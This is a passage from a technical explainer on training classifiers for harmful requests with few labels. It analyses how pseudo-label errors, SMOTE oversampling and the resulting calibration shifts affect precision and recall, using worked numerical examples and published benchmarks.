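Now suppose the mistakes are concentrated in certain kinds of request. The 200 harmful requests with correct labels all ask for malware, and the 150 with wrong labels are all threats. The other 150 ask about toxins and have no pseudo-labels. The student labels them harmless because they resemble ordinary chemistry questions. The 498 false positives all come from a group of 800 harmless questions about computer security, and the student now labels all 800 harmful.

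| | Teacher | Student, scattered mistakes | Student, concentrated mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests labelled harmful | 200 | 500 | 200 |
| Harmless requests labelled harmful | 498 | 0 | 800 |
| Harmful requests labelled harmless | 150 | 0 | 300 |
| Precision of harmful pseudo-labels | 29% | 100% | 20% |
| Overall pseudo-label accuracy | 99.3% | 100% | 98.9% |

When mistakes are concentrated, contamination and erosion both get worse in the second round. Every group then has a single label, so a third round would change nothing. Real groups are less tidy, but a teacher's mistakes are still likely to be concentrated, because a model that misjudges one threat tends to misjudge similar ones. *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) uses the expansion condition to argue that noisy pseudo-labels can still help rare classes. In the simple model,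 these labels help only if the correct label already has the majority in each group.

Even scattered mistakes can make the student fail if there are slightly more of them. If 250 harmful requests entered the training set labelled harmless, instead of 150, the wrong label would be the more common one in every harmful group, and the student would miss all 500. The teacher's overall accuracy would fall only from 99.3% to 99.2%.

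Another problem appears if the student isn't always confident. A well-calibrated student trained on the scattered mistakes would give harmful requests a score of 200/350, or 0.57. With an acceptance threshold of 0.95, none of them would pass, while nearly all the harmless requests, which would score about 0.005, would be accepted as harmless. The pseudo-labels in the second round would all be correct, but they would include no examples of harm. Methods such as CReST and debiased pseudo-labelling are designed to prevent this shortage of rare-class examples.

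### A better ranking with a worse threshold

Self-training can also fail gradually, over many rounds. Takahashi (2022), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, analysed a classifier that scores an item with features x as:

score = w · x + B

The weights w determine how the classifier ranks items. The constant B shifts all the scores equally, which has the same effect as moving the decision threshold. The data come from two overlapping bell-shaped clusters, and each round uses a new batch of unlabelled items.

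Over many small updates, w can turn towards the best possible direction, so the ranking improves. But the standard penalty on large weights shrinks w but not B in every round. When one class is rarer, B grows relative to w until it dominates the score. In the case Takahashi solves exactly, the classifier eventually puts every item in the common class.

Takahashi derived these results with a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but they agreed well with simulations. With unequal classes, self-training did better than training on the labelled data alone, but much worse than training on the true labels. Keeping B at the value learned from human labels and moving gradually from soft to hard pseudo-labels closed nearly all of that gap, even when the rare class made up 20% of the data.

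A 20% share is still forty times the prevalence in the running example, and Takahashi warns that the initial B may be poor if the labelled set is very small. Even so, the analysis suggests that a team should check the ranking before discarding a self-trained classifier. If the ranking has improved, resetting the decision threshold on human-labelled traffic may be enough.

### When self-training helps a rare class

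Some experiments on imbalanced data show large gains from pseudo-labelling. Yang and Xu (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Labels for Improving Class-Imbalanced Learning*, made versions of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class had 5,000 labelled images and the smallest had 50. They trained a teacher, used it to pseudo-label five times as many new images, and trained a student on everything. Test error fell from 29.6% to 18.7% when the unlabelled pool had the same imbalance as the labelled data, to 17.5% when the pool was balanced, and to 20.1% when it was twice as imbalanced.

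They repeated the experiment on SVHN, a set of digits from photographs of house numbers. The smallest class had ten labelled images out of about 2,500, close to the running example's ten harmful requests out of 2,000. The error fell from 20.0% to 14.7%. On both datasets, the rare classes tended to gain more than the common ones.

Their theory explains both the gains and their limits. Imagine that each item has a single score, with an average of μ₁ in the positive class and μ₂ in the negative class. The best boundary, if both classes matter equally, is the midpoint (μ₁ + μ₂) / 2. A student can estimate it by averaging the scores in each pseudo-labelled group and taking the point halfway between the two averages. Let p be the precision of the positive pseudo-labels and q that of the negative ones. With more and more unlabelled data, the estimate approaches:

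(μ₁ + μ₂) / 2 + (p − q)(μ₁ − μ₂) / 2

More data removes the random error but not the second term, which is zero only if the pseudo-labels are equally precise for both classes.

In the running example, p is 0.29 and q is 0.998. If harmful requests score 1 on average and harmless ones 0, the boundary should be at 0.5, but the student puts it at about 0.14. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, this shift raises the false-positive rate from 0.6% to 24%. A larger pool would only make the student converge more reliably to the wrong boundary.

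The experiments also had advantages that a company with live traffic would lack. For CIFAR-10, Yang and Xu used a separate classifier, trained to recognize the ten classes, to select the pool from 80 million images. For SVHN, they used the true labels to set the class sizes in the pool and then removed the labels. A company can't assemble such a pool without already having a good classifier for harmful requests. The test sets were also balanced, so mistaking common items for rare ones hurt the results much less than it would on real traffic. And images of a digit vary far less than harmful requests do, so ten examples cover more of the class.

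Yang and Xu's gains disappeared when they mixed too many images from outside the ten classes into the unlabelled pool. With a labelled set whose largest class was 50 times the size of its smallest, self-training helped only if at least about 60% of the pool was relevant. Below that, adding the unlabelled images could make the classifier worse than using none. At 60% relevance, the imbalance among the relevant images also had to be no more than 50 to 1. In the running example, harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1.

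These limits come from one image dataset, so they are not general cut-offs. But Yang and Xu warn that applications such as medical diagnosis may be among the harder cases, because positive cases remain scarce however many unlabelled records a team collects. Harmful requests are also scarce in unlabelled data, even when a team collects more of it.

### Which groups gain?

The teacher's starting accuracy on a group may matter more than the group's size. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, studied this across several semi-supervised methods, which learn from labelled and unlabelled items together. (This is a different Zhu from the author of the work on label propagation.) For each group of items, they calculated a benefit ratio:

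benefit ratio = (accuracy with pseudo-labels − baseline accuracy) / (accuracy with all true labels − baseline accuracy)

The baseline is a model trained only on the small labelled set. A ratio of 1 means the unlabelled items helped as much as they would have if people had labelled them all, and a negative ratio means the unlabelled items made the classifier worse for that group.

Groups with a higher baseline accuracy generally had higher ratios, even when all groups were the same size. This is because a group gains from having more training examples but loses from having wrong labels, and the teacher makes more mistakes on groups it already handles badly. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with 150 human labels, two of the ten classes got worse under one method and four under another. But some classes with a baseline accuracy below 30% also gained, perhaps because these methods keep revising their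 pseudo-labels during training.

Zhu and colleagues also tested online comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset. They divided the comments by whether they were toxic and whether they mentioned Asian, Black, Latino or white people, which gave eight groups. With 400 human labels and the natural mix of comments, five groups had benefit ratios of 22–29%. The other three lost accuracy:

- toxic comments mentioning white people (−10%);
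- non-toxic comments mentioning Black people (−8%); and
- non-toxic comments mentioning Latino people (−14%).

Lower accuracy on non-toxic comments means more false alarms, so pseudo-labelling made the classifier flag more harmless comments that mentioned Black or Latino people, even though the average benefit ratio across the eight groups was positive. Some groups were small, with only 282 toxic comments mentioning Latino people in the whole dataset, so the exact figures are uncertain. Biased teachers are also a concern in the hate-speech experiments discussed later.

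Balancing the groups in both the labelled set and the pool left one group with a negative ratio. Also doubling the human labels to 800 made all eight ratios positive, between 4% and 25%. A team could balance its labelled set this way, but balancing the pool would require labels it doesn't have, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

These results are compatible with Yang and Xu's finding that rare classes gained most. A rare class can gain if the teacher already classifies it fairly well, as it might with a digit. The harmful class in the running example is rare and varied, so some kinds of harm may benefit while others lose. If the teacher was trained on several malware requests but only one threat, self-training could raise overall recall by finding more malware requests while making the classifier worse at finding threats.

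## What does SMOTE do, and does it still help?

In the recipe described earlier, a team uses SMOTE to balance the labelled set before training the teacher. Recent comparisons suggest that most of SMOTE's benefit comes from making the classifier more likely to label an item positive, which a team can achieve more easily by lowering the decision threshold.

### The interpolation rule

Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, proposed the method as an alternative to duplicating rare examples. It takes a rare-class example x_i, finds its five nearest neighbours among the other rare-class examples, and picks one of them, x_j, at random. It then places a new point on the line between the two and gives it the rare-class label:

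x_new = x_i + λ (x_j − x_i)

The step λ is a random number between 0 and 1. In the paper's own example, x_i is (6, 4) and x_j is (4, 3), so the difference is (−2, −1). If λ comes out as 0.3, the new point is:

(6, 4) + 0.3 × (−2, −1) = (5.4, 3.7)

The paper's pseudo-code differs slightly from this description because it draws a separate λ for each coordinate. With λ = 0.3 for the first and 0.8 for the second, the new point would be (5.4, 3.2), which is off the line. Later work generally uses a single λ.

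Chawla and colleagues explained why SMOTE works better than duplication by describing its effect on decision trees, which divide the data into boxes. If a rare example appears many times, a tree tends to draw a small box around that spot. Points spread between the rare examples lead it to draw a larger box, which is more likely to contain new rare items. On mammogram data with 260 calcifications among 11,183 items, they combined SMOTE with undersampling, which removes some of the common examples. This gave a ROC-AUC of 0.933, compared with 0.926 for undersampling alone. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

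The company in the running example has ten harmful requests and 1,990 harmless ones, so it would need 1,980 synthetic examples to balance the classes, or 198 for each real harmful request. Ten points form only 45 pairs, so all the synthetic examples would lie on at most 45 line segments. Restricting SMOTE to near neighbours also has little effect here, because five neighbours are more than half of the nine other harmful requests. About one random sample in fifteen would contain five or fewer harmful requests, which is too few for standard SMOTE to run.

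### Is a point between two positives positive?

SMOTE creates synthetic points between harmful examples and labels them harmful. This is reasonable if the harmful class fills one compact region, but it fails if harmless items lie between the harmful ones. Chawla and colleagues saw a likely case of this in the Adult dataset, where SMOTE did no better than undersampling. Some features of the rare class varied widely in that dataset, and they suspected that this made the synthetic points overlap with the common class and cause false positives.

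Researchers can test the assumption by hiding part of the common class, running SMOTE on the rest, and checking whether the synthetic points land near the hidden items. Hassanat and colleagues did this and reported that synthetic points often lay closer to hidden common-class items than to rare ones, according to the survey *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, November 2026). The evidence comes from one research group and a few datasets, and few others have checked. Only six of the survey's 71 empirical studies examined the resampled data directly.

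Because SMOTE interpolates, it also can't produce points outside the region that its starting examples span. *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet, 2026) proves this, and also proves that SMOTE produces very few points near the outer edge of the rare class. If the ten harmful requests include no threats, SMOTE has no threat to start from, however many examples it makes.

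SMOTE also spreads mistakes in the human labels. Suppose one of the ten requests labelled harmful is actually harmless. It is the starting point for 198 synthetic examples and, on average, the neighbour for another 198, so about a fifth of the synthetic examples have a mislabelled endpoint. Duplication would copy the mistake into only a tenth of the harmful examples.

### Borderline-SMOTE, ADASYN and other variants

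Intharah and colleagues break the SMOTE rule into six choices:

- which rare examples to start from;
- how many new points to make from each;
- which neighbour to pair it with;
- where to put the new point;
- what to remove afterwards; and
- whether to generate points once or repeatedly during training.

They studied 36 variants, each of which changes at least one of these choices.

Borderline-SMOTE differs from SMOTE mainly in which harmful examples it starts from. It uses a harmful example only if at least half, but not all, of its nearest neighbours in the whole labelled set are harmless, so the new points concentrate where the classes meet.

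ADASYN (adaptive synthetic sampling) changes how many points each example gets. If r_i is the share of harmless items among the nearest neighbours of example i, and G is the total number of new points, the example gets:

g_i = G × r_i / Σ r

Suppose three harmful requests have one, three and five harmless items among their five nearest neighbours. If ADASYN makes 900 synthetic points, it generates 100 from the first request, 300 from the second and 500 from the third.

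If all of a harmful request's nearest neighbours are harmless, Borderline-SMOTE doesn't generate synthetic examples from it, while ADASYN gives it the largest share of them. ADASYN's approach is better if the request is the only example of a real kind of harm, and worse if it is a labelling mistake. At a prevalence of 0.5%, many harmful requests could be isolated like this, and their position alone isn't enough to tell which case applies.

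The choice of variant seems to matter little. In the papers surveyed, proposed methods beat SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner, and 68 of the 69 studies that proposed a method concluded that their own was best. But about half of the 71 empirical studies chose settings using results on the evaluation data, which favours whichever method was tuned most. In 2019, Kovács, who had no method to promote, compared 85 oversamplers on 104 datasets, and the best beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009 in ROC-AUC. When Intharah and colleagues reran nine simple variants with two strong classifiers, each variant's median difference from SMOTE was at most 0.002 in both ROC-AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC).

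### What happened when researchers tuned the threshold

Until about 2022, most evidence for SMOTE came from comparisons that used weak classifiers and a fixed decision threshold. Chawla and colleagues did find that SMOTE with undersampling worked better than changing the threshold, but they tested this on one dataset with one kind of decision tree.

In *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) ran a much broader test on 73 datasets. They tested older classifiers and three modern ones that combine many small decision trees, including XGBoost and CatBoost. SMOTE raised the average ROC-AUC of a single decision tree from 0.790 to 0.808. CatBoost, the best classifier in the study, averaged 0.889 without SMOTE and 0.887 with it.

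F1 depends on the threshold, and SMOTE improved CatBoost's F1 no more than choosing a better threshold did. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, SMOTE raised F1 from 0.444 to 0.529, and duplicating rare examples raised it to 0.525. Choosing the threshold on held-out data, without any oversampling, raised it to 0.532.

### The 2026 benchmark

Intharah and colleagues found the same pattern in a benchmark of their own, which compared SMOTE with no resampling on 106 datasets and six classifiers, or 636 pairs. SMOTE did better in:

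- 83.5% of pairs by G-mean;
- 61.8% by F1;
- 49.7% by ROC-AUC; and
- 34.3% by PR-AUC.

G-mean, the most popular measure in this literature, combines recall with the share of harmless items that the classifier correctly leaves alone:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false-positive rate))

G-mean doesn't measure precision, so it can rise even when a change makes a classifier much worse on real traffic. The company's classifier from the first section, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, has a G-mean of 0.944. Suppose a lower threshold raises recall to 96% and the false-positive rate to 5%. G-mean rises to 0.955, but the classifier flags 4,975 harmless requests along with 480 harmful ones. Its precision drops from 31% to 9%, and its F1 from 0.46 to 0.16.

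ROC-AUC and PR-AUC depend only on how the classifier ranks items, so moving the threshold can't improve them. SMOTE raised ROC-AUC in about half the pairs but lowered PR-AUC, which is more informative when positives are rare, in most of them. So in general it did not help classifiers separate the classes.

The benchmark also included remedies that take less computation. Class weights leave the data unchanged and make each rare example count more in the training loss. In the running example, each harmful request would count 199 times as much as a harmless one. The table shows the median difference in performance between each remedy and SMOTE with two strong classifiers, a random forest and gradient boosting.

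| Remedy | ROC-AUC (forest / boosting) | PR-AUC (forest / boosting) | G-mean (forest / boosting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 0.000 / 0.000 | +0.006 / 0.000 | −0.046 / −0.042 |
| Class weights | 0.000 / −0.002 | 0.000 / −0.002 | +0.002 / −0.001 |
| Tuned threshold | 0.000 / 0.000 | +0.006 / 0.000 | +0.039 / +0.040 |
| Duplicating rare examples | 0.000 / −0.004 | 0.000 / −0.001 | −0.010 / −0.007 |

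A tuned threshold beat SMOTE by about 0.04 even on G-mean, the measure where SMOTE looks best. Class weights did about as well as SMOTE on every measure.

Intharah and colleagues tested SMOTE on 38 tasks with TabPFN-3.5, a model pretrained on many other tables. The model did worse with SMOTE, which lowered its ROC-AUC by a median of 0.017 and its PR-AUC by 0.032.

Medians hide some variation. On a separate collection of tasks from 30 sources, SMOTE raised the PR-AUC of gradient boosting by more than 0.01 for ten sources and lowered it by more than 0.01 for five. SMOTE may be worth testing on a given dataset, but a team should compare it with a tuned threshold and class weights, not just with an untreated classifier.

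### When oversampling does help

Elor and Averbuch-Elor recommend oversampling when a team can't change the decision threshold, for instance in an old system that outputs only labels. Even then, they found that duplicating examples was as good as SMOTE for strong classifiers.

SMOTE helps weak classifiers more. With a small neural network, F1 averaged 0.188 at a threshold of 0.5, 0.303 with a tuned threshold and 0.411 with SMOTE. But duplicating rare-class examples reached 0.398, so most of the gain came from giving the rare class more weight in training rather than from interpolation. Kovács also found that SMOTE did better on average than no oversampling for all four classifiers tested, none of which was a strong ensemble. This matters for harmful-content detection because teams often put a small neural network or a simple linear model on top of text embeddings.

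SMOTE might also help when the imbalance is extreme, but the evidence is mixed. Sakho and colleagues compared rebalancing methods on 13 datasets, using random forests and PR-AUC. On 11 of them, doing nothing was best. They then removed rare examples to make the imbalance worse, and looked at six datasets, original or thinned out, on which at least one method clearly beat doing nothing. SMOTE helped on three of the six and hurt on the other three. With the rare class cut to 1%, it raised PR-AUC from 0.198 to 0.224 on a dataset of speech sounds, but lowered it from 0.298 to 0.242 on the California dataset. Even though the six were selected because rebalancing helped, SMOTE's average was only 0.391, compared with 0.388 for doing nothing and 0.393 for class weights.

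Sakho and colleagues designed a variant that did better, averaging 0.409. It draws new points from a bell-shaped distribution around an example and its neighbours, so they can fall outside the region that the real examples span. By default, though, it needs one more neighbour than there are input variables. For embeddings of 768 numbers, it would need at least 770 harmful examples, and a team with that many would have little need for the method.

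Most of these results come from datasets with more positives than the running example has. Tuning a threshold also requires positives. With ten harmful requests, measured recall can change only in steps of ten percentage points, so the best threshold is very uncertain. SMOTE avoids the need to choose a threshold only by training the classifier as if half of all requests were harmful, which is far from true of real traffic.

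### What SMOTE does to predicted probabilities

A classifier trained on balanced data tends to overestimate how likely the rare class is. This matters for self-training, as the next section explains.

In the benchmark, SMOTE worsened the Brier score in 470 of the 636 pairs. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Intharah and colleagues also describe several medical studies with similar results. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found in 2022 that logistic regression with SMOTE strongly overestimated risk and ranked patients no better than logistic regression without it. Of 14 studies that compared calibration with and without oversampling, nine found that oversampling made calibration worse, four found no harm and one had mixed results.

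*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) found a smaller effect with random forests and gradient boosting on five datasets. Liu measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted and observed share of positives across groups of predictions with similar confidence. SMOTE raised this error from 0.052 to 0.061, class weights to 0.058, and undersampling to 0.186.

The type of classifier probably explains part of the disagreement. Logistic regression has a constant term that adjusts directly to the class ratio of its training data, whereas a random forest can still give low scores in regions with no examples of the rare class. A linear model on text embeddings is closer to logistic regression in this respect.

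An average calibration error can also look small because positives are rare. In the most imbalanced of Liu's datasets, only 1.4% of items were positive, and SMOTE raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.019. That error, 1.9 percentage points, is larger than the share of positives.

Liu shows that recalibration, which fits a curve from the classifier's scores to the frequencies observed in held-out data, can repair the damage. One such method, Platt scaling, cut the average error after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021. A simple formula that adjusts the scores for the true class ratio didn't work. For gradient boosting, the error rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Liu attributes this to the formula's assumption that only the ratio has changed, when SMOTE also changes what the rare examples look like. Recalibration therefore needs real labelled items. Liu set aside 30% of the training data for it, which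 in the running example would leave about seven harmful requests for training and three for recalibration.

### Oversampling before splitting the data

A common mistake is to oversample the labelled data before splitting it into training and test sets. This makes SMOTE look much better than it is, because synthetic examples made from test items end up in the training set. Splitting the data first and oversampling only the training set avoids this.

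The leak is severe when there are few positives. In the running example, each harmful request is an endpoint for an average of 396 synthetic examples. If the company then puts a random 20% of the data in the test set, about 317 of the synthetic examples made from each harmful test request end up in the training set. Some are almost identical to the test request, so a classifier can score well by memorizing them. The test set will also be about half harmful, because it contains synthetic examples too, so precision on it will be a poor estimate of precision on real traffic.

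Intharah and colleagues read 110 papers that applied resampling to practical problems and estimate that 37% of such papers make this mistake. They found no clear improvement over time. They also found eight studies that measured the mistake's effect, and all eight reported that it inflated results. In research on predicting premature birth, Vandewiele and colleagues identified more than 20 studies with near-perfect scores that dropped sharply once the data were split correctly.

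Only nine of these 110 papers compared resampling with class weights or a tuned threshold. Only two reported PR-AUC, while 92 reported accuracy. A published success with SMOTE is therefore weak evidence unless the paper reports when it split the data and what it compared SMOTE with.

### Can you interpolate between two texts?

SMOTE can't interpolate between raw texts, because no sentence lies 30% of the way from "Write malware that steals passwords" to "Grow a toxin at home". Chawla and colleagues suggested turning documents into word counts first, but interpolating between the counts for these two sentences would give a document with 0.7 of the word "malware" and 0.3 of the word "toxin".

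Embeddings avoid this difficulty because they are already lists of continuous numbers, so the SMOTE formula applies unchanged. But the formula doesn't guarantee that any text corresponds to the new point, or that such a text would be harmful. Imagine an embedding with only three numbers, which measure how much a text concerns malware, how much it concerns toxins, and whether it asks for instructions:

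| Text | Malware | Toxins | Asks for instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write malware that steals passwords | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grow a toxin at home | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Midpoint of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| How can a toxicology lab protect its computers from malware? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

SMOTE would label the midpoint harmful, although it coincides with a harmless question. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and separate meanings much better, so an exact match is unlikely. The midpoint could also fall in a region where no real text lands, and it would then teach the classifier little about real requests. Interpolation makes more sense between two requests of the same kind, such as two ways of asking for a keylogger. With ten harmful requests on different subjects, though, most of the five nearest neighbours will be of a different kind.

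A person can't easily catch such mistakes, because an ordinary embedding model doesn't turn a point back into text. Reviewers can at least read harmful examples written by a language model, discussed later.

### Why long embeddings make it harder

SMOTE relies on near neighbours, and points with many coordinates have few of them. Sakho and colleagues show that the typical distance between a synthetic point and its starting point is of the order of:

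(K / n)^(1/d)

Here K is the number of neighbours, n the number of rare examples and d the number of coordinates. With K = 5 and n = 1,000, the formula gives 0.07 for two coordinates and 0.99 for 768, as a fraction of the size of the region the class occupies, ignoring constants. In two dimensions, SMOTE therefore makes near-copies of the original examples, which Sakho and colleagues identify as a weakness of the default setting. In 768 dimensions, it mostly joins points that are far apart. Real embeddings vary mainly in fewer directions, so the effect will be less extreme, but ten examples are few for any realistic number of directions.

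Joining distant points also makes the synthetic examples less varied than real ones. If the two endpoints are independent of each other, the variance of the new point is, on average, a fixed share of the variance of the real examples:

average of (1 − λ)² + λ² = 2/3

As a result, synthetic examples cluster near the average of the harmful class. In the balanced training set, 1,980 of the 1,990 harmful examples would be synthetic. A flexible classifier could therefore reach a low training loss by learning to recognize interpolated points and still miss real harmful requests.

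Experiments support some of this concern. According to Intharah and colleagues, Blagus and Lusa showed in 2013 that SMOTE reduces the variability of high-dimensional data without changing the class averages, and that for most classifiers it helps less than undersampling. On the five datasets in the 2026 benchmark with at least 100 variables, using SMOTE gave a higher G-mean than not resampling in 24 of 30 pairs, but a higher PR-AUC in only nine.

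### What experiments on text have found

In *Synthetic Feature Augmentation Improves Generalization Performance of Language Models*, Choudhary, Thiels and Salehinejad (2025) applied SMOTE to text embeddings from models such as BERT, an early language model. They used two sets of film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and a set of news articles on four topics. They made some classes rare by cutting them to between 8 and 1,024 examples. A small neural network then classified the embeddings.

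The network was consistently more accurate with SMOTE than without it, though the gain was smaller on the news articles. SMOTE also worked better than a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate new embeddings. Interpolated embeddings can therefore be useful for training even when the rare class has very few real examples.

These results don't show that SMOTE beats simpler remedies, because Choudhary and colleagues didn't compare it with class weights or a tuned threshold. They also used balanced test sets, where accuracy is the average of recall and the share of negatives classified correctly. Accuracy, like G-mean, can therefore rise when a classifier labels more items positive. A small neural network is also the kind of classifier for which Elor and Averbuch-Elor found the largest gains, and duplicating examples matched most of those gains.

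The task was also easier than finding harmful requests. Two favourable film reviews share a subject and an attitude, so a point between them probably represents another favourable review. The harmful requests in the running example have much less in common.

Intharah and colleagues limit their verdict against SMOTE to tabular data, where each item is a row of measurements such as age or blood pressure. They say that images, text and learned representations need separate evidence. An embedding is also a row of numbers, but a pretrained model has arranged those numbers by meaning, so interpolation might work better on embeddings than on ordinary high-dimensional data. Research on images gives some reason to rebalance only after a network has learned its representations. Kang and colleagues found in 2020 that networks did better when they learned representations from the natural mix of classes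 and only the final classifier was retrained on balanced data.

To find out whether SMOTE still helps with harmful requests, researchers would have to compare it with duplication, class weights and a tuned threshold on the same embeddings, and measure precision and recall at a realistic prevalence.

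## What happens when SMOTE is used inside self-training?

Combining the two methods can create problems that neither has alone. SMOTE inflates the confidence scores that self-training uses to choose pseudo-labels, and when pseudo-labels wrongly mark examples as harmful, SMOTE generates more synthetic examples from them. The few experiments that come close to testing the combination suggest that SMOTE adds little once a team has tuned the classifier.

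### Where to oversample

A team can use SMOTE at three points, and each exposes it to different errors.

| Design | What SMOTE interpolates between | Errors it can copy |
|---|---|---|
| Oversample the human labels, then train the teacher | Requests that people labelled harmful | Human labelling mistakes and missing kinds of harm |
| Oversample the pseudo-labelled pool, then train the student | Requests that people or the teacher labelled harmful | All of the above, plus the teacher's false positives |
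| Create synthetic points without labels and let a model label them | Human-labelled requests | Human labelling mistakes, plus the model's mistakes about the synthetic points |

The recipe in the first section oversamples the human-labelled examples, as Leonardelli and colleagues did for Italian hate speech. This keeps the teacher's mistakes out of SMOTE, but the company in the running example would have only ten harmful requests to start from. Oversampling the pseudo-labelled pool provides hundreds of starting points, many of them mislabelled. If a model labels the synthetic points, there is no need to assume that everything between two harmful requests is harmful.

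### How oversampling inflates the teacher's confidence

The effect on confidence is easiest to see in terms of odds, which are p / (1 − p) for a probability p. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request with features x is harmful are:

odds(harmful | x) = [π / (1 − π)] × [P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless)]

The first factor depends only on the prevalence π. The second measures how typical the request is of each class. If a team rebalances its training data to 50:50 without changing what either class looks like, the first factor becomes 1. A classifier that fits the balanced data perfectly will therefore overstate the odds of harm on real traffic by a factor of:

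(1 − π) / π

At a prevalence of 0.5%, that factor is 199. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19, but the real odds are 19 / 199, or about 0.095, so the real probability of harm is about 9%.

| Score after rebalancing | Real probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5% |
| 0.90 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 33% |
| 0.995 | 50% |
| 0.9997 | 94% |

With an acceptance threshold of 0.95, the teacher labels some requests harmful that are more likely to be harmless, namely any that score between 0.95 and 0.995. How many of the accepted requests are harmless depends on how well the teacher separates the classes. Suppose a good teacher, with a ROC-AUC of 0.98, relies on one feature that follows a bell curve in each class, with averages three standard deviations apart. It scores a pool of 100,000 requests, 500 of them harmful, and labels those above 0.95 harmful and those below 0.05 harmless.

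| | Rebalanced scores | Scores corrected for prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests labelled harmful | 349 | 53 |
| Harmless requests labelled harmful | 652 | 1 |
| Harmful requests labelled harmless | 3 | 118 |
| Precision of harmful pseudo-labels | 35% | 98% |

Both columns use the same teacher and the same ranking of requests. Rebalancing nearly eliminates erosion (harmful requests labelled harmless) but causes severe contamination (harmless requests labelled harmful). A team could avoid most of both by using the corrected scores to accept harmful pseudo-labels and the rebalanced scores to accept harmless ones. It would then have only 53 correct harmful pseudo-labels, probably for requests most like the harmful ones the teacher already detects.

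### How to undo the shift

If the oversampled training data contain a share ρ of harmful examples, the correction is:

real odds = predicted odds × [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − ρ) / ρ]

Milder oversampling causes a smaller shift. With ρ = 20% instead of 50%, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a real probability of 28%. For logistic regression trained on balanced data, the correction subtracts ln(199), or 5.3, from the constant term.

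Training on a labelled set sampled 50:50 causes the same shift, even without synthetic examples. The balanced sets that Dinută and colleagues drew from WildGuardMix would cause it if a company used one to train a teacher for live traffic. The formula corrects the shift only if the examples in each class resemble that class in live traffic, so it would fail if the makers of the set had looked for borderline cases.

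Intharah and colleagues report that in 2024 Piccininni and colleagues derived a correction for random resampling. Randomly duplicating or removing examples leaves each class much the same, so a correction for the class ratio can work. SMOTE changes the harmful class as well as the ratio, so the correction is only approximate after SMOTE.

A team can also recalibrate the scores on held-out human labels. In Liu's tests, this brought calibration back to about its level without resampling. But in simulations by Carriero and colleagues (also described by Intharah and colleagues), recalibration could not always repair the damage from rebalancing. Recalibration is especially difficult here because the scores that matter are above 0.99, and a small held-out sample contains hardly any requests that score that high.

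A team with few positives may do better by training the teacher on a random sample without oversampling. If it oversamples, it can accept a fixed number of the highest-ranked requests instead of every request above a threshold. In the ideal case, oversampling shifts the odds without changing the ranking, so it would not affect which requests the team accepts.

### When SMOTE starts from wrong labels

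Oversampling the pseudo-labelled pool makes the teacher's false positives into starting points for synthetic examples. Suppose 30% of the requests labelled harmful are actually harmless, and SMOTE pairs requests independently of whether their labels are right. The synthetic points then divide as follows:

- two harmful endpoints: 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%
- one harmful and one harmless endpoint: 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%
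- two harmless endpoints: 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

Only about half the synthetic points join two truly harmful requests, whereas duplicating requests would produce examples that are 70% correct. Some of the mixed points may still be good examples of harm, especially those close to their harmful endpoint. The synthetic points also have the same average position as duplicates would, so a linear classifier that relies mainly on class averages may perform only slightly worse. A flexible classifier could be affected more, because the mixed points fill the space where the boundary should run. *GK-SMOTE* (2025), which proposes a version of SMOTE for noisy labels, also warns that interpolation can make label noise worse near the boundary.

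In the contamination example from the section on pseudo-labelling, the teacher labelled 698 requests harmful, but only 200 of them were. If SMOTE paired these requests independently, only 8% of the pairs would join two truly harmful requests. To balance the 698 requests against the 98,150 labelled harmless, SMOTE would create about 97,000 synthetic examples, of which only about 8,000 would come from two truly harmful requests. For 90% of the synthetic examples to come from such pairs, the harmful pseudo-labels would need a precision of about 95%.

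### What if the mistakes cluster?

SMOTE pairs near neighbours, so the two points in a pair are not independent. Let h be the chance that a truly harmful starting point gets a truly harmful partner. If 30% of the harmful labels are wrong, the share of synthetic points with two truly harmful endpoints is 0.7 × h. This share is close to 70% when the false positives are far from the truly harmful requests, because h is then close to 1. It falls to 28% when the false positives are mixed in among the harmful requests and h is 0.4.

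Clustering therefore produces more good synthetic points, but it also makes the bad ones more damaging. If all the false positives are questions about computer security, SMOTE fills that region with points labelled harmful, with no mixed points to signal the error.

Balancing also weakens the student's ability to correct the teacher. In the simple model from the section on pseudo-labelling, the student gives every request in a group of similar requests the group's most common pseudo-label. After balancing, the student labels a whole group harmful if the group's share of harmful pseudo-labels is above the pool's average, assuming the synthetic points stay within their group. In the example, that average is 0.7% (698 out of 98,848).

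Suppose the pool contains 10,000 harmless questions about computer security and the teacher labels 100 of them harmful. Without oversampling, the student learns from the 9,900 correct labels and classifies all 10,000 questions as harmless. With balanced classes, it classifies them all as harmful, because 1% is above the average rate of harmful labels in the pool. Its score for them is only 0.59, so they would not pass an acceptance threshold of 0.95 in the next round. They would pass if the teacher had mislabelled 12% of them, compared with 95% without oversampling.

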